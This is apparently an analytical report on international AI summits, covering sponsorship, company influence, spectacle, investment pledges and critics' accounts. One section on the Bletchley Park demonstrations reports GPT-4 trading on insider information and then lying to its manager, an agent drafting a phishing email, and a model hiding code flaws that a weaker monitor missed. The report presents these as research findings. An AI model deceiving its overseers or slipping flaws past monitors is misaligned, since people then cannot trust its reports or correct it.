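| Diamond | 250,000 | A "showcase" on the Centre Stage, a talk on another stage, a welcome address to speakers | A seat at the UN leaders' lunch, two at the governance lunch, help with up to three private meetings |
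| Gold | 150,000 | A talk on a smaller stage | A seat at the governance lunch |
| Gala dinner | 130,000 | A welcome address and a 10-minute presentation | A reserved table for the sponsor's guests |
| Leaders Lounge | 100,000 | A 30-minute presentation | Four days in the lounge for VIPs |
| Workshop | 35,000 | Two hours that the sponsor designs and leads | Two passes to the lounge |
| Equipped stand | 4,800 to 15,800 | None | None |

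Diamond and Gold sponsors also got exhibition space and a visit from ITU's secretary-general on her tour of the stands. The brochure listed private meetings with "registered attendees", so sponsors were not guaranteed a meeting with a minister, though ministers did attend. At the other UN meeting in the building that week, ITU also offered top sponsors help with private meetings and let them moderate a leaders' session on the main stage.

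ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists what each sponsor paid in cash. The 39 payments for that year's AI for Good summit total about 2.8 million francs, roughly two thirds of it from companies, some of them state-owned. The Swiss government, which co-convened the event, paid the most, 260,000 francs. The law firm DLA Piper paid 250,000, the full Diamond price. TII and China Telecom each paid 187,500, equal to the Diamond price less the 25% discount that ITU had offered its members on large packages in 2024. Microsoft, the Diamond sponsor that ITU named before the summit, paid 180,000.

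The three big Chinese telecoms operators, all state-owned, together paid about 545,000 francs, more than twice as much as Microsoft and Amazon combined, although discussion of the summit tends to concentrate on American technology companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear among the summit's sponsors for 2025, but Google gave ITU 786,000 francs that year for a project on AI skills and robotics, over three times DLA Piper's fee. Anyone studying influence over the organisers would need to examine such projects as well as sponsorships.

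Much less is public about New Delhi. Exhibitors learned the price of a stand only after the organisers had reviewed their expression of interest, according to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Expo 2026*. Business Today reported that the sale of space raised 670 million rupees, which is about 1.7 million rupees per exhibitor if there were 400. Prices probably varied widely between a start-up's table and a large company's pavilion. No published price list shows whether a stand also came with a speaking slot.

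National pavilions also had sponsors. In *Open Call for Sponsorship*, the organisers of the UK pavilion invited AI companies to become partners and promised them "significant brand visibility", without stating a price. One of the pavilion's aims was to reinforce Britain's legacy in shaping norms on AI safety. A company could therefore put its name beside a government's message about the risks of the company's own products.

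### From attendance to influence

The evidence for a sponsor's presence, for its speaking slots and for its influence on the programme differs greatly, but critics often treat the three as the same thing.

Sponsors attended, and ITU's accounts name them. In New Delhi, the exhibitors included Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, whose senior leaders had confirmed they would take part, according to CIO Insider's *NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI among 400 Exhibitors at India AI Expo* (2026).

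The evidence that sponsors got speaking slots at AI for Good is nearly as strong, because the price list can be compared with the programme. Three of the six people ITU listed for the speakers' welcome reception came from Microsoft, DLA Piper and the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte had paid 130,000 francs, the exact price of the gala dinner. Of the 53 people listed in the programme for the invitation-only lunch with UN leaders, seven came from TII, DLA Piper, Deloitte and Microsoft, including Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn. Nearly all the others were from the UN and other international bodies. These seats were valuable because the list included the heads of the International Labour Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization.

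Payment was evidently not the only way to get on stage, or even the usual way for famous speakers. ITU's 2025 brochure advertised 16 of them, six of whom worked for companies (Amazon, Amini, Cognizant, Deloitte, Hugging Face and Meta). Only Amazon and Deloitte are listed among that year's cash sponsors. Salesforce is not listed either, though Benioff was the only guest in a Centre Stage interview. Some of these companies may have paid in an earlier year or in kind, but the simpler explanation is that ITU wanted famous speakers to attract an audience. Birhane's 37 industry speakers therefore cannot all have bought their places, and she did not say that they had.

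Sponsors could change the content at least by adding to it. ITU sold workshops with the promise that the sponsor's interests would be "up for debate and on the agenda", and its list of topics for 2025 marks one, brain-computer interfaces, as "sponsored". The label suggests that the topic was included because somebody paid, though it may well have deserved a session anyway. Most of the stage time on sale was for presenting a company's "use case", a format poorly suited to discussing what might go wrong with the product.

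Rights groups could use the sponsorship system too. The Geneva Academy, a centre for human rights law, paid 30,000 francs and was one of the summit's session partners. On the first afternoon, its Geneva Human Rights Platform took part in a two-hour workshop on AI and human rights with Birhane and the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. The payment was probably for that workshop, in which case sponsorship put a present-day harm on the programme. But a standard workshop room had only 50 seats, and the workshop's first 20 minutes overlapped with Benioff's session on the Centre Stage. Charities that couldn't pay 30,000 francs had to wait for an invitation to get their subjects discussed.

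There is hardly any evidence that sponsors removed or softened anything. Birhane alleges that the organisers put the interests of big technology companies and sponsors first, but she infers this from the mix of speakers and her own treatment, and does not report that a sponsor intervened. Proof would need something like an earlier version of the programme with a session that was later removed, and an email or witness linking the removal to a sponsor's complaint.

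Sponsors may not have needed to complain. Organisers who hope Microsoft will pay again next year have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and Microsoft was again a Diamond sponsor in 2026, according to ITU. Such caution would be an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it would leave almost no trace in the records. But ITU invited both Birhane and Whittaker to the Centre Stage in a year when Microsoft was paying for the top package, and organisers who were systematically protecting their sponsors would have made safer choices.

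The order of events also counts against a strong version of the claim. AI for Good has focused on useful applications since 2017, long before it charged 250,000 francs for a showcase, so it already suited sponsors who wanted to present them. Their money may have helped keep that focus, but this is harder to test.

### The argument for and against inviting companies

Organisers have two main replies to the charge that too many companies took part. One is that companies know things nobody else does. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) argued that AI's risks depend on how developers design a system, what data they train it on and how people use it, so governments, academics, companies and civil society had to work on them together. A laboratory knows what its unreleased model did in testing, and officials who leave it out have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

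The other reply is that only a company can make a promise about its own models, so a minister who wants a company to test a system before release needs someone from that company who can agree to it. A third consideration is that Matt Clifford aimed to put the most powerful developers under scrutiny, as UKTN reported.

Opponents answer that companies have many other ways to reach governments, while a union or a rights group may get one chance a year. Companies also have an interest in the conclusion. Gupta objects to a format in which companies negotiate with states almost as equals over rules that will bind those companies. Birhane objects that appearing under the UN's name makes a company look more responsible, whatever it does elsewhere. ITU's own marketing supports this objection, since ITU told sponsors in its 2023 brochure that they would "boost credibility to stand out from competitors".

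The figures support the organisers' reply best at Bletchley Park. The companies there included most of the leading developers, which had both the knowledge and the models to make promises about, though companies probably didn't need a third of the places for either purpose. The reply is much weaker for AI for Good, which had no negotiated commitments for companies to sign. Its largest private payer was a law firm, DLA Piper, which had a seat at the UN leaders' lunch because its Diamond package included one, not because it had special knowledge of frontier models.

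A better defence of AI for Good would be that sponsors may have helped to make it free to attend. The basic pass cost 490 francs in 2024, with exemptions for the poorest countries among others, and was free to everyone in 2025, so a student or a small charity could hear Whittaker without paying. This defence is somewhat weaker for 2026, when visitors needed a premium pass to enter the Centre Stage, according to Palexpo's *AI for Good Global Summit*.

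None of these replies justifies keeping other people out. An executive can explain test results or commit to running tests with a trade unionist in the room. Space was limited at Bletchley Park, where each extra guest displaced another. It was much less limited in New Delhi, where the summit had ten exhibition halls but still held its leaders' day without civil society.

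## Demonstrations, celebrity moments and investment pledges

Exhibits, famous guests and investment pledges can get more attention than anything on a summit's agenda. The best-known examples include a press conference with robots, a simulated crime by an AI trader, a prime minister's interview with Elon Musk and an announcement of 109 billion euros in investment. Each has a known organiser and drew press coverage, but there is rarely evidence of what ministers believed beforehand, so a case study cannot establish that the event changed a government's priorities. It can sometimes rule out that the event caused a particular decision, if the government had already announced that decision.

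### Robots in Geneva

On 7 July 2023, ITU closed its AI for Good summit with a press conference by nine humanoid robots, some with their makers beside them. According to the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), the moderator said the aim was to showcase the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics, and how it could support the UN's development goals. One robot, Sophia, said that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently than people because they lacked the same biases.

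Accounts differ on how far the robots' answers were prepared. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* calls the exchange "spontaneous, unscripted". But the Associated Press reported in KSAT's *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023) that the organisers did not specify how much of it was scripted or programmed. Sophia's manufacturer, Hanson Robotics, employs writers who write some of its lines. The organisers also asked reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and blamed delays on the internet connection. Both accounts could be true if ITU meant only that nobody had agreed the questions in advance, since a robot can answer an unexpected question with a prepared line.

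Coverage of the robots' press conference concentrated on jobs and rebellion. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) and *Robots say they won’t steal jobs, rebel against humans* both put the reassurance in the headline. The reassurance was worthless as evidence about risk because the answers came from a script or a language model, not from anything the robots intended. The second article also reported mixed answers from the robots on whether they should submit to stricter regulation, although their makers were sitting next to them and could have been asked instead.

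ITU's article opens with a joke from the press conference and mentions only later that participants had proposed a register of AI applications and a global observatory on AI. The robots may have helped journalists notice the summit, but neither ITU nor the press linked the event to any government decision.

The exhibition has grown much larger since then. ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) advertised 20,000 square metres of floor space, more than 100 live demonstrations and a K-pop group of deaf and hearing-impaired artists. The organisers also aired doubts about AI through a festival of ten AI-made short films on the technology's ethical and social implications.

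Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) covered the opening day in eight captioned photographs. Five showed robots, including one dancing and one performing martial arts. Two showed people attending, and one showed an art installation that turned brainwaves into patterns. Xinhua is China's state news agency and had a reason to favour Chinese robots, which appear in at least three of the pictures. Still, its choice illustrates that a photograph can show what a robot does without explanation, which gives robots an advantage over other subjects at the summit.

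### Safety demonstrations at Bletchley Park

The British government used demonstrations to draw attention to risks. Two days before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the government, announced 10-minute presentations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It hoped they would "raise awareness of frontier AI risk". The AI Safety Institute (2024), which took over the taskforce's work, later said the purpose was to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research". A week after the summit, Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that much of the material had not been peer reviewed (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

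The demonstration that attracted the most press interest came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its researchers made GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, the trader at a fictional investment company and told it that insider trading was illegal. In invented messages, an employee then warned that the company was close to bankruptcy, and a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip in 70% of runs. When its manager asked about inside information, it often denied having any, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit the trade.

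Delegates from governments, civil society and AI laboratories saw Apollo Research's results on strategic deception on 1 November, according to its *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023). Apollo concluded that more capable systems that deceive their overseers could lead to loss of human control. But its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that his team "had to look for" such a scenario and that GPT-4 was not plotting, though he thought the step to models that could deceive in a meaningful way was not very big. The AI Safety Institute cautioned that a single example could not show how often such deception would happen in real use.

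The demonstration was therefore useful as proof that the behaviour was possible, but it did not show that the behaviour was common. Apollo Research also stood to gain if governments wanted more testing, and it had proposed delegate activities to the taskforce before the summit.

Some of the other demonstrations were less alarming. In one by METR, another testing organisation, researchers told an AI agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. On one attempt, the agent researched him accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Redwood Research had one model hide flaws in computer code and a weaker model look for them, and the weaker model missed about half.

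The demonstrations may have drawn more attention to loss of control, but they do not seem to have convinced the delegates that it was imminent. According to CSIS, the delegates regarded the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk, although they resolved to define decisions that people should not hand over to AI.

The government has claimed much more for the demonstrations. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), wrote that the demonstrations and the government's discussion paper led nine companies to agree to let governments test their next models, and led ministers to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. The demonstrations cannot have led to the institute, because Sunak announced it on 26 October, six days before the delegates saw them.

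The demonstrations' influence on the testing agreement is harder to judge because the agreement came on the second day. But several large companies had already promised the taskforce early access to their models in June, and Matt Clifford told MPs that the agreement continued work begun over the summer. He also said the organisers had always intended to hold a session for like-minded countries on the second day. The plan therefore predated the demonstrations, though they may have made it easier for companies to sign.

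Preparing the demonstrations may have mattered more than showing them. In June the taskforce had one full-time researcher, with three years' experience of frontier AI. By the end of October its team had 150 years of combined experience. Mian called the summit "an important test" for the taskforce. This fits the idea of a summit as a deadline, which can change what the host's officials do even if the guests learn nothing new.

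### Why discrimination is harder to stage

"Loss of control" is an abstract phrase, and in 2023 it mostly referred to systems that did not yet exist. The trading demonstration gave ministers a concrete example they could follow in minutes. A single run included a temptation, a crime and a lie, and it was easy to imagine the same events at a real bank.

The demonstration on bias had stronger numbers but no comparable story. The AI Safety Institute's researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a model advise them on careers as a friend might. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and a career as a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. No single answer looks wrong, since history is a good career. The discrimination appears only when someone compares many answers, so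 a teenager who sees only her own couldn't detect it.

Slow harms are hard to stage for a different reason. A 10-minute demonstration cannot show an occupation shrinking over ten years, and an audience looking at a data centre cannot see how much electricity it uses.

These obstacles can be overcome. Clifford told MPs that most people who saw the demonstration of bias thought the next generation of models would have to deal with the problem. He mentioned the demonstration to rebut reports that the summit had excluded bias, which suggests that few people outside the room had heard about the demonstration. By contrast, the BBC and Fortune (2023) both covered the trading agent within days.

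In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a present harm vivid by describing an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. She asked whether that was not "existential for him". One person's misfortune is easier to picture than a difference between two percentages. But campaigners who want to use a real case have to find a victim who knows what happened and is willing to appear, while Apollo could invent the company, employees and crime in its demonstration.

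The prospect of a vivid catastrophe can also mislead governments. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments' past good-faith warnings about a "Cyber 9/11" diverted effort from the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. His example supports the fear that dramatic risks displace dull ones, but it does not show that the same will happen with AI, where the dramatic risk may prove to be real.

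### Sunak's conversation with Musk

On the evening of 2 November 2023, after the Bletchley Park summit had closed, Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk at Lancaster House in London. The audience was made up of business leaders, and the interview was not broadcast live, according to The Irish News (2023). It was later shown on Musk's social media platform, X.

Musk predicted that there would "come a point where no job is needed", and Sunak replied that work gave people purpose (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*). Musk also warned that a humanoid robot could chase a person anywhere, and argued for an off switch. He supported regulation, saying that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*).

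Much of the British press found the event absurd. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* collected reactions including The Guardian's comparison of Sunak to an "eager chatshow host" and a Sky News editor's complaint about 40 minutes of "softball questions". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, thought it fair to ask whether the prime minister's office had needed to "yield so much of the framing to Musk" to get the interview.

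The government had largely left mass automation to other bodies, and Musk, its celebrity guest, brought it back into the discussion, much as Schattschneider would have expected of a newcomer. But he presented it as the distant end of all work, which gives a minister little help in responding to a call centre that is cutting staff this year.

It is harder to say which risks the conversation made more prominent overall. CSIS called it a "representative conclusion" to the summit because both the conversation and the summit put long-term risks first. Gill, however, described prime-time news of the summit as dominated by driverless cars and possible cancer cures. Both accounts are impressions, and the two observers may have watched different programmes. Delegates heard something different in the closed sessions, which Poppy Gustafsson, chief executive of the security firm Darktrace, said were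 more "measured" than she expected (LBC, *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss*, 2023).

No decision seems to have come out of the interview. One of Musk's companies was among the nine that agreed to government testing, but Sunak had announced that agreement before the interview began. The promise of an interview might have helped bring Musk to the summit, though there is no direct evidence for this.

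### The 109 billion euros in Paris

Before the Paris summit opened, Emmanuel Macron announced that the private sector would invest more than 109 billion euros in AI in France, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*. The total included 20 billion that Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, intended to spend, and financing from the United Arab Emirates that "might total" 50 billion in the coming years, so nearly two thirds of it was an intention or an upper limit.

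It is unclear how much of the money was new. The French Foreign Ministry listed the 109 billion among the summit's results. A government speech published by Vie publique, an official French information site, described the investments as "confirmed" at the summit, which could also describe projects companies had already planned. Neither source separates new plans from old ones.

France also had a regular occasion for such announcements in Choose France, a yearly meeting for investors whose ninth edition took place in June 2026. Without the AI summit, some of the 109 billion might have been announced at Choose France a few months later. Investors also had other reasons to commit money, since OpenAI had announced its 500-billion-dollar Stargate project in the United States weeks before the summit.

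No public tally appears to show how much of the 109 billion has been spent. The next round of pledges suggests that such totals can include much more than firm commitments. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the sum announced at Choose France in 2026 at 93 billion euros, with up to 75 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026), only 45 billion of the 93 billion was contractually firm, all of it from SoftBank, and the rest consisted of conditional ceilings and plans spread over several years. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gave a higher total for the same event and reported warnings that the electricity grid and slow approvals could delay construction.

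In November 2026 Macron was still looking for money. He wanted a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, with part of Europe's capacity reserved for European companies, and estimated that this would cost about 50 billion euros over five years (Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). This target is separate from the 2025 pledges, so it does not prove that investors broke them, but evidently those pledges had not met the need for funding.

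The announcement certainly shaped how people saw the summit. A head of government who hears that France has raised 109 billion euros is likely to worry about falling behind, and the obvious remedy is to build more data centres.

### Photographs, a record and 200 billion dollars in New Delhi

Two small embarrassments at the New Delhi summit became well known. A university exhibited a robot dog that turned out to be a commercial product, and some chief executives on stage did not join hands when others did. The robot dog raised a question about what India could build for itself, which at least related to the summit's concern about dependence on foreign technology, while the executives' failure to join hands drew attention to rivalry between companies.

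Neither moment is a good guide to what governments or companies did. Leading frontier AI companies, though rivals, endorsed the same two voluntary commitments at the summit. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, who said that anyone who saw only the "photo ops" would think the summit was all about Silicon Valley's impact in India. Surman had met people away from the cameras who wanted to build open-source AI suited to their own cultures.

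The Indian government ran a campaign encouraging students and other citizens to pledge to use AI responsibly, ethically and transparently. In 24 hours, 250,946 people took the pledge, which set a Guinness World Record, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. The campaign may have introduced many of them to the idea that AI can do harm. But it put the responsibility on users, who can keep the pledge without affecting how companies train or test models. Nobody appears to have checked whether the people who took it behaved differently afterwards.

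The investment total was larger than the French one a year earlier and even harder to interpret. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected more than 200 billion dollars of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. Most of the main pledges that Nolan and the government magazine list either run for much longer than two years or were not new.

| Investor | Billion US dollars | Timing |
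|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio | 110 | Over seven years |
| Adani Group | 100 | By 2035 |
| Microsoft | 17.5 | Already committed in 2025 |
| Google, in Visakhapatnam | 15 | Already announced in October 2025 |
| Tata Group, in Maharashtra | 11 | Not stated |
| Lightspeed | 10 | Not stated |
| General Catalyst | 5 | Over five years |
| Investors led by Blackstone, in the start-up Neysa | 0.6 | Not stated |

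If Reliance and Adani spend at an even rate, they will invest about 51 billion dollars in the first two years (roughly 31 and 20 billion). Adding every other pledge in the table in full, including the old ones, brings the two-year total to about 110 billion, little more than half of the minister's figure. He may have known of deals that these lists omit, or the conglomerates may plan to spend early. More likely, the 200 billion includes spending planned over the next decade, not just the next two years. Most of the money is not due yet, so it is too early to judge whether the investors will deliver.

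### Whether spectacle crowds out substance

The case that spectacle displaces substance is strongest for the Paris summit. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, called the summit a "successful fundraiser". The organisers sidelined the international scientific report on AI safety, while banners promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also gave companies no slot in the programme to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

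However, the fundraising may not have caused these omissions. Macron's envoy had played down the gravest risks well before the summit, and a French government that shared her views might have left them out even without the pledges. The pledges and the neglect of safety probably both followed from a decision to treat AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

A summit can attract senior leaders without spectacle. Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went to Bletchley Park, which had no trade fair or investment round. Defenders of spectacle can argue that it attracts leaders who would otherwise stay at home. According to the French Foreign Ministry, 28 heads of state or government and 468 business leaders came to the Paris summit. But leaders who come for a trade fair may have little time for anything else.

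Campos and Touzet offer a better precedent for defending showcases, the 1955 Geneva conference on civilian uses of nuclear energy, to which governments sent technical experts. By their account, the exchange of knowledge drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting international forum during the Cold War. An event about benefits can therefore lead to work on risks. It probably helped that the participants were specialists explaining to one another how to use the technology safely, which resembles the closed presentations at Bletchley Park more than a demonstration of a dancing robot.

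## What organisers' guests and critics reported

Journalists filmed the robots, but the evidence of how organisers decided what a speaker could show or which guests could come on the leaders' day comes mostly from the people involved. Each saw only part of an event, and many had a cause to promote.

### The changes to Abeba Birhane's keynote

On 8 July 2025, ITU officials told Abeba Birhane to change her AI for Good keynote about two hours before she was due to give it. They must have known her views. She had served on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body, according to AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), and the organisers had invited her to a panel discussion every year. She had always declined, but she told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she accepted this time because a keynote would let her reach people who needed to hear her message.

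Birhane's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025) recounts that she sent an abstract more than a month before her talk and the slides a week before. The title was "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. Nobody objected until the morning of the talk, when she received an early email calling her in to rehearse. The organisers then gave her a choice between a fireside chat without slides and a keynote with some material removed. She later told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that she went through the slides one by one with three men, one of whom she described as ITU's "deputy secretary".

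Birhane agreed to most of the changes but would not remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that these five would not stand out. When she refused, they told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. She suspects they did so because another speaker nearby had mentioned that she could talk to The New York Times.

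The table compares the original talk, as Birhane described it, with the altered slides in Birhane's *AI for Social Good* (2025) and the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025). The transcript lacks the opening minutes.

| Material | Original talk | Talk as given |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Palestine and Israel | Named | Not named |
| The crime that technology companies helped to commit | Genocide | War crimes |
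| Meta | A slide on illegal downloading of data | Slide removed; Meta named only over its carbon emissions |
| "No AI for War Crimes", with five company logos | Included | Kept |
| Biased data, welfare algorithms, low-paid data work, energy use | Included | Kept |

On stage, Birhane still accused Microsoft and Google by name of working with governments that enabled war crimes. She called on the UN to end its partnerships with the companies she had mentioned, and on governments to regulate cloud computing as a "dual use" technology, one with civilian and military uses. Listeners who had missed the news might not have known which war she meant, though she was wearing a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with the Palestinian cause. She remembers that some people walked out and that the applause at the end was loud.

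Most of the details come from Birhane alone, although she says Meredith Whittaker, who spoke next, was a witness. ITU told Coda Story that all speakers were welcome to share their "personal viewpoints" but did not deny demanding the cuts, which indirectly supports her account. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from ITU had contacted her afterwards or apologised. The official video lacks the first five or six minutes of her talk. The organisers did not tell her why, and the cause may have been a technical fault.

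### Member states and sponsors

Since ITU gave no reason for the cuts, the only guide to its motives is what it wanted to remove.

Deleting the mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel looks like caution about politics between member states. ITU's member governments, including Israel's, elect its leaders and provide much of its money. If ITU let a keynote speaker accuse a member of genocide, it could expect an official complaint. The phrase "war crimes", with no country named, was much less likely to draw one.

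The Meta slide involved no government, so removing it could only protect Meta from embarrassment or ITU from a legal dispute. Sponsorship is a poor explanation for the removal, because Meta was not a cash sponsor of the summit that year.

The dispute over the logos is better evidence that the organisers wanted to protect sponsors. Microsoft and Amazon paid for sponsorship that year, and Google was funding a separate ITU project. The offer to add hundreds of other logos makes sense only if the organisers objected to singling out these companies, rather than to discussing military uses of AI.

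Birhane concluded that ITU wanted to protect business, not people. However, she could criticise Microsoft, a top-tier sponsor, from the main stage but could not mention Israel, which might suggest that ITU feared its member states more than its sponsors. The comparison is imperfect because she had already given way on Israel when she took a stand over the logos, and ITU might have yielded on Israel too if she had refused. She has not reported that any government or sponsor asked for the cuts.

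Bachrach and Baratz's test for a non-decision requires a grievance and evidence of what suppressed it. This case has an unusually good record of both, with slides from before and after the cuts and a witness to the negotiation. It is weaker evidence of which AI risks the organisers wanted to avoid. They left in nearly all of the speaker's evidence on present harms, including a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam that failed even though its designers had taken great care to make it fair. They mainly objected to her naming those responsible. In Entman's terms, she could still define the problem, but the cuts removed part of her account of its cause.

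The cuts also drew attention to the criticism they removed. Two days after the talk, Jefford (2025) led the Geneva newsletter *Daily Brief* with the accusation that ITU had censored criticism of Israel and big technology companies. Later that year, Birhane gave the full version of the talk at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival.

### Bletchley Park from outside and inside

Two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak in a letter that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

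Their examples of harm were ordinary, such as a worker fired by an algorithm or a loan applicant judged by postcode. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". But they wrote before anyone had spoken at the summit, so they could judge only the plans and the guest list. They were right that it was a closed event. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables.

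Some guests at the summit made a similar complaint. On the first day, 11 organisations there published a joint statement calling for regulation of well-established harms (Center for Democracy & Technology, *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique*, 2023). The signatories also wanted more voices from outside the Global North, although they were based in the UK and the US (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Post-Summit civil society communique*, 2023). Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings researcher who attended, told Scientific American that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material that AI systems learn from (*AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*).

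Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief, attended the same day and left with a much better opinion of the summit. In his article for the Blavatnik School of Government, he argued that the alternative was no summit, rather than a better one. He said governments and companies had never had such a conversation when the internet was young, and people were still suffering cyberattacks as a result. He thought it mattered that officials now had the outline of a framework, a group of people to work with and two more meetings to prepare for.

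Martin also describes more varied discussions than the letter-writers expected. Fear of extinction dominated some of them, "but by no means all". Meta sent Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, and Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, who took a relatively relaxed view of AI's dangers. This fits poorly with the theory that AI companies promoted catastrophic risk to distract attention from their products, since one of the largest was arguing the opposite.

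Martin and the letter-writers disagreed less about the facts than about how to judge the summit, which he compared with doing nothing and they compared with the summit they wanted. He raised concerns that the letter-writers could have endorsed. He conceded that the necessary discussion was far bigger than 100 people, worried that large companies could capture regulation, and feared that hype about extinction would divert effort from present problems.

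The best-placed critic was Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which had also signed the open letter. She was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to AI Now's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. On the second day she warned government leaders and company executives that a handful of private companies could entrench their dominance (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). The Bletchley Declaration does not mention market concentration, but countries had agreed to it the day before, so her speech came too late to affect it.

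### Complaints from both sides in Paris

Fifteen months later, safety researchers said in Paris that the organisers had pushed their subject aside. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, criticised the statement, and Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet criticised the programme. Campos found that sessions on safety frameworks were missing. He had a professional interest in them because he had founded SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management.

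Other critics of the industry liked the wider agenda more. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that France's theme of AI in the public interest had given campaigners room to propose alternatives to industry-led AI. Many campaigners used it to argue for more competition, and the Paris Statement does mention market concentration. Looking back almost a year later, though, Deshmukh and colleagues thought Macron's boasting about French companies was what had lasted in the news.

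The wider agenda also left some groups concerned with present harms dissatisfied. Hickok and colleagues describe working groups with "variable impact", and cite a press release in which Access Now, a digital rights group, called the summit a missed opportunity for human rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that discussion of present harms was also muted, which is more persuasive because present harms were not his main concern.

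### Open admission and a closed day in New Delhi

Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had signed the critics' joint statement at Bletchley Park. In New Delhi she praised the organisers for opening the summit to people without invitations. But she pointed out that it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that civil society was shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the chief executives of major technology companies were there. She was speaking on a panel with Karen Hao, a journalist and author of a book about OpenAI. Alanoca and Okolo, who reported her remarks, describe it as the summit's only all-women panel and say the organisers gave it the last session of the last day, in a "far-off room".

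Anyone can check the summit's dates, but not how many people stayed away because of them, and China sent a delegation despite the holiday. The closed day is better evidence of a deliberate choice, and Hickok and colleagues also reported it. The remote room is the weakest evidence of the three, because a summit with 793 public events had to put some of them in bad rooms at bad times, and nobody has published a comparison of who was given which rooms and times.

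Hao's main concern was that companies were taking control of terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". As a result, she argued, Sam Altman could support regulation while meaning little more than voluntary standards. The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, which fits her description, but governments wrote it, and some had their own reasons to avoid binding rules.

The fullest record of what civil society guests did in New Delhi comes from two organisations that ran their own meetings. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together companies, rights groups and academics, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi paid for about 50 people to travel, mostly from the Global South. GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* (2026) reports that nearly 300 academics and campaigners came to a forum on 16 February, and over 400 people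 to a larger meeting the next day.

The published breakdown of the second meeting covers 360 people, of whom 40% came from civil society, 13% from governments, and 10% each from industry and academia. The AI for Good main stage was nearly the reverse, with almost half its speakers from industry. The organisers of the alternative meeting still took sponsorship from Google, Amazon and Airbnb.

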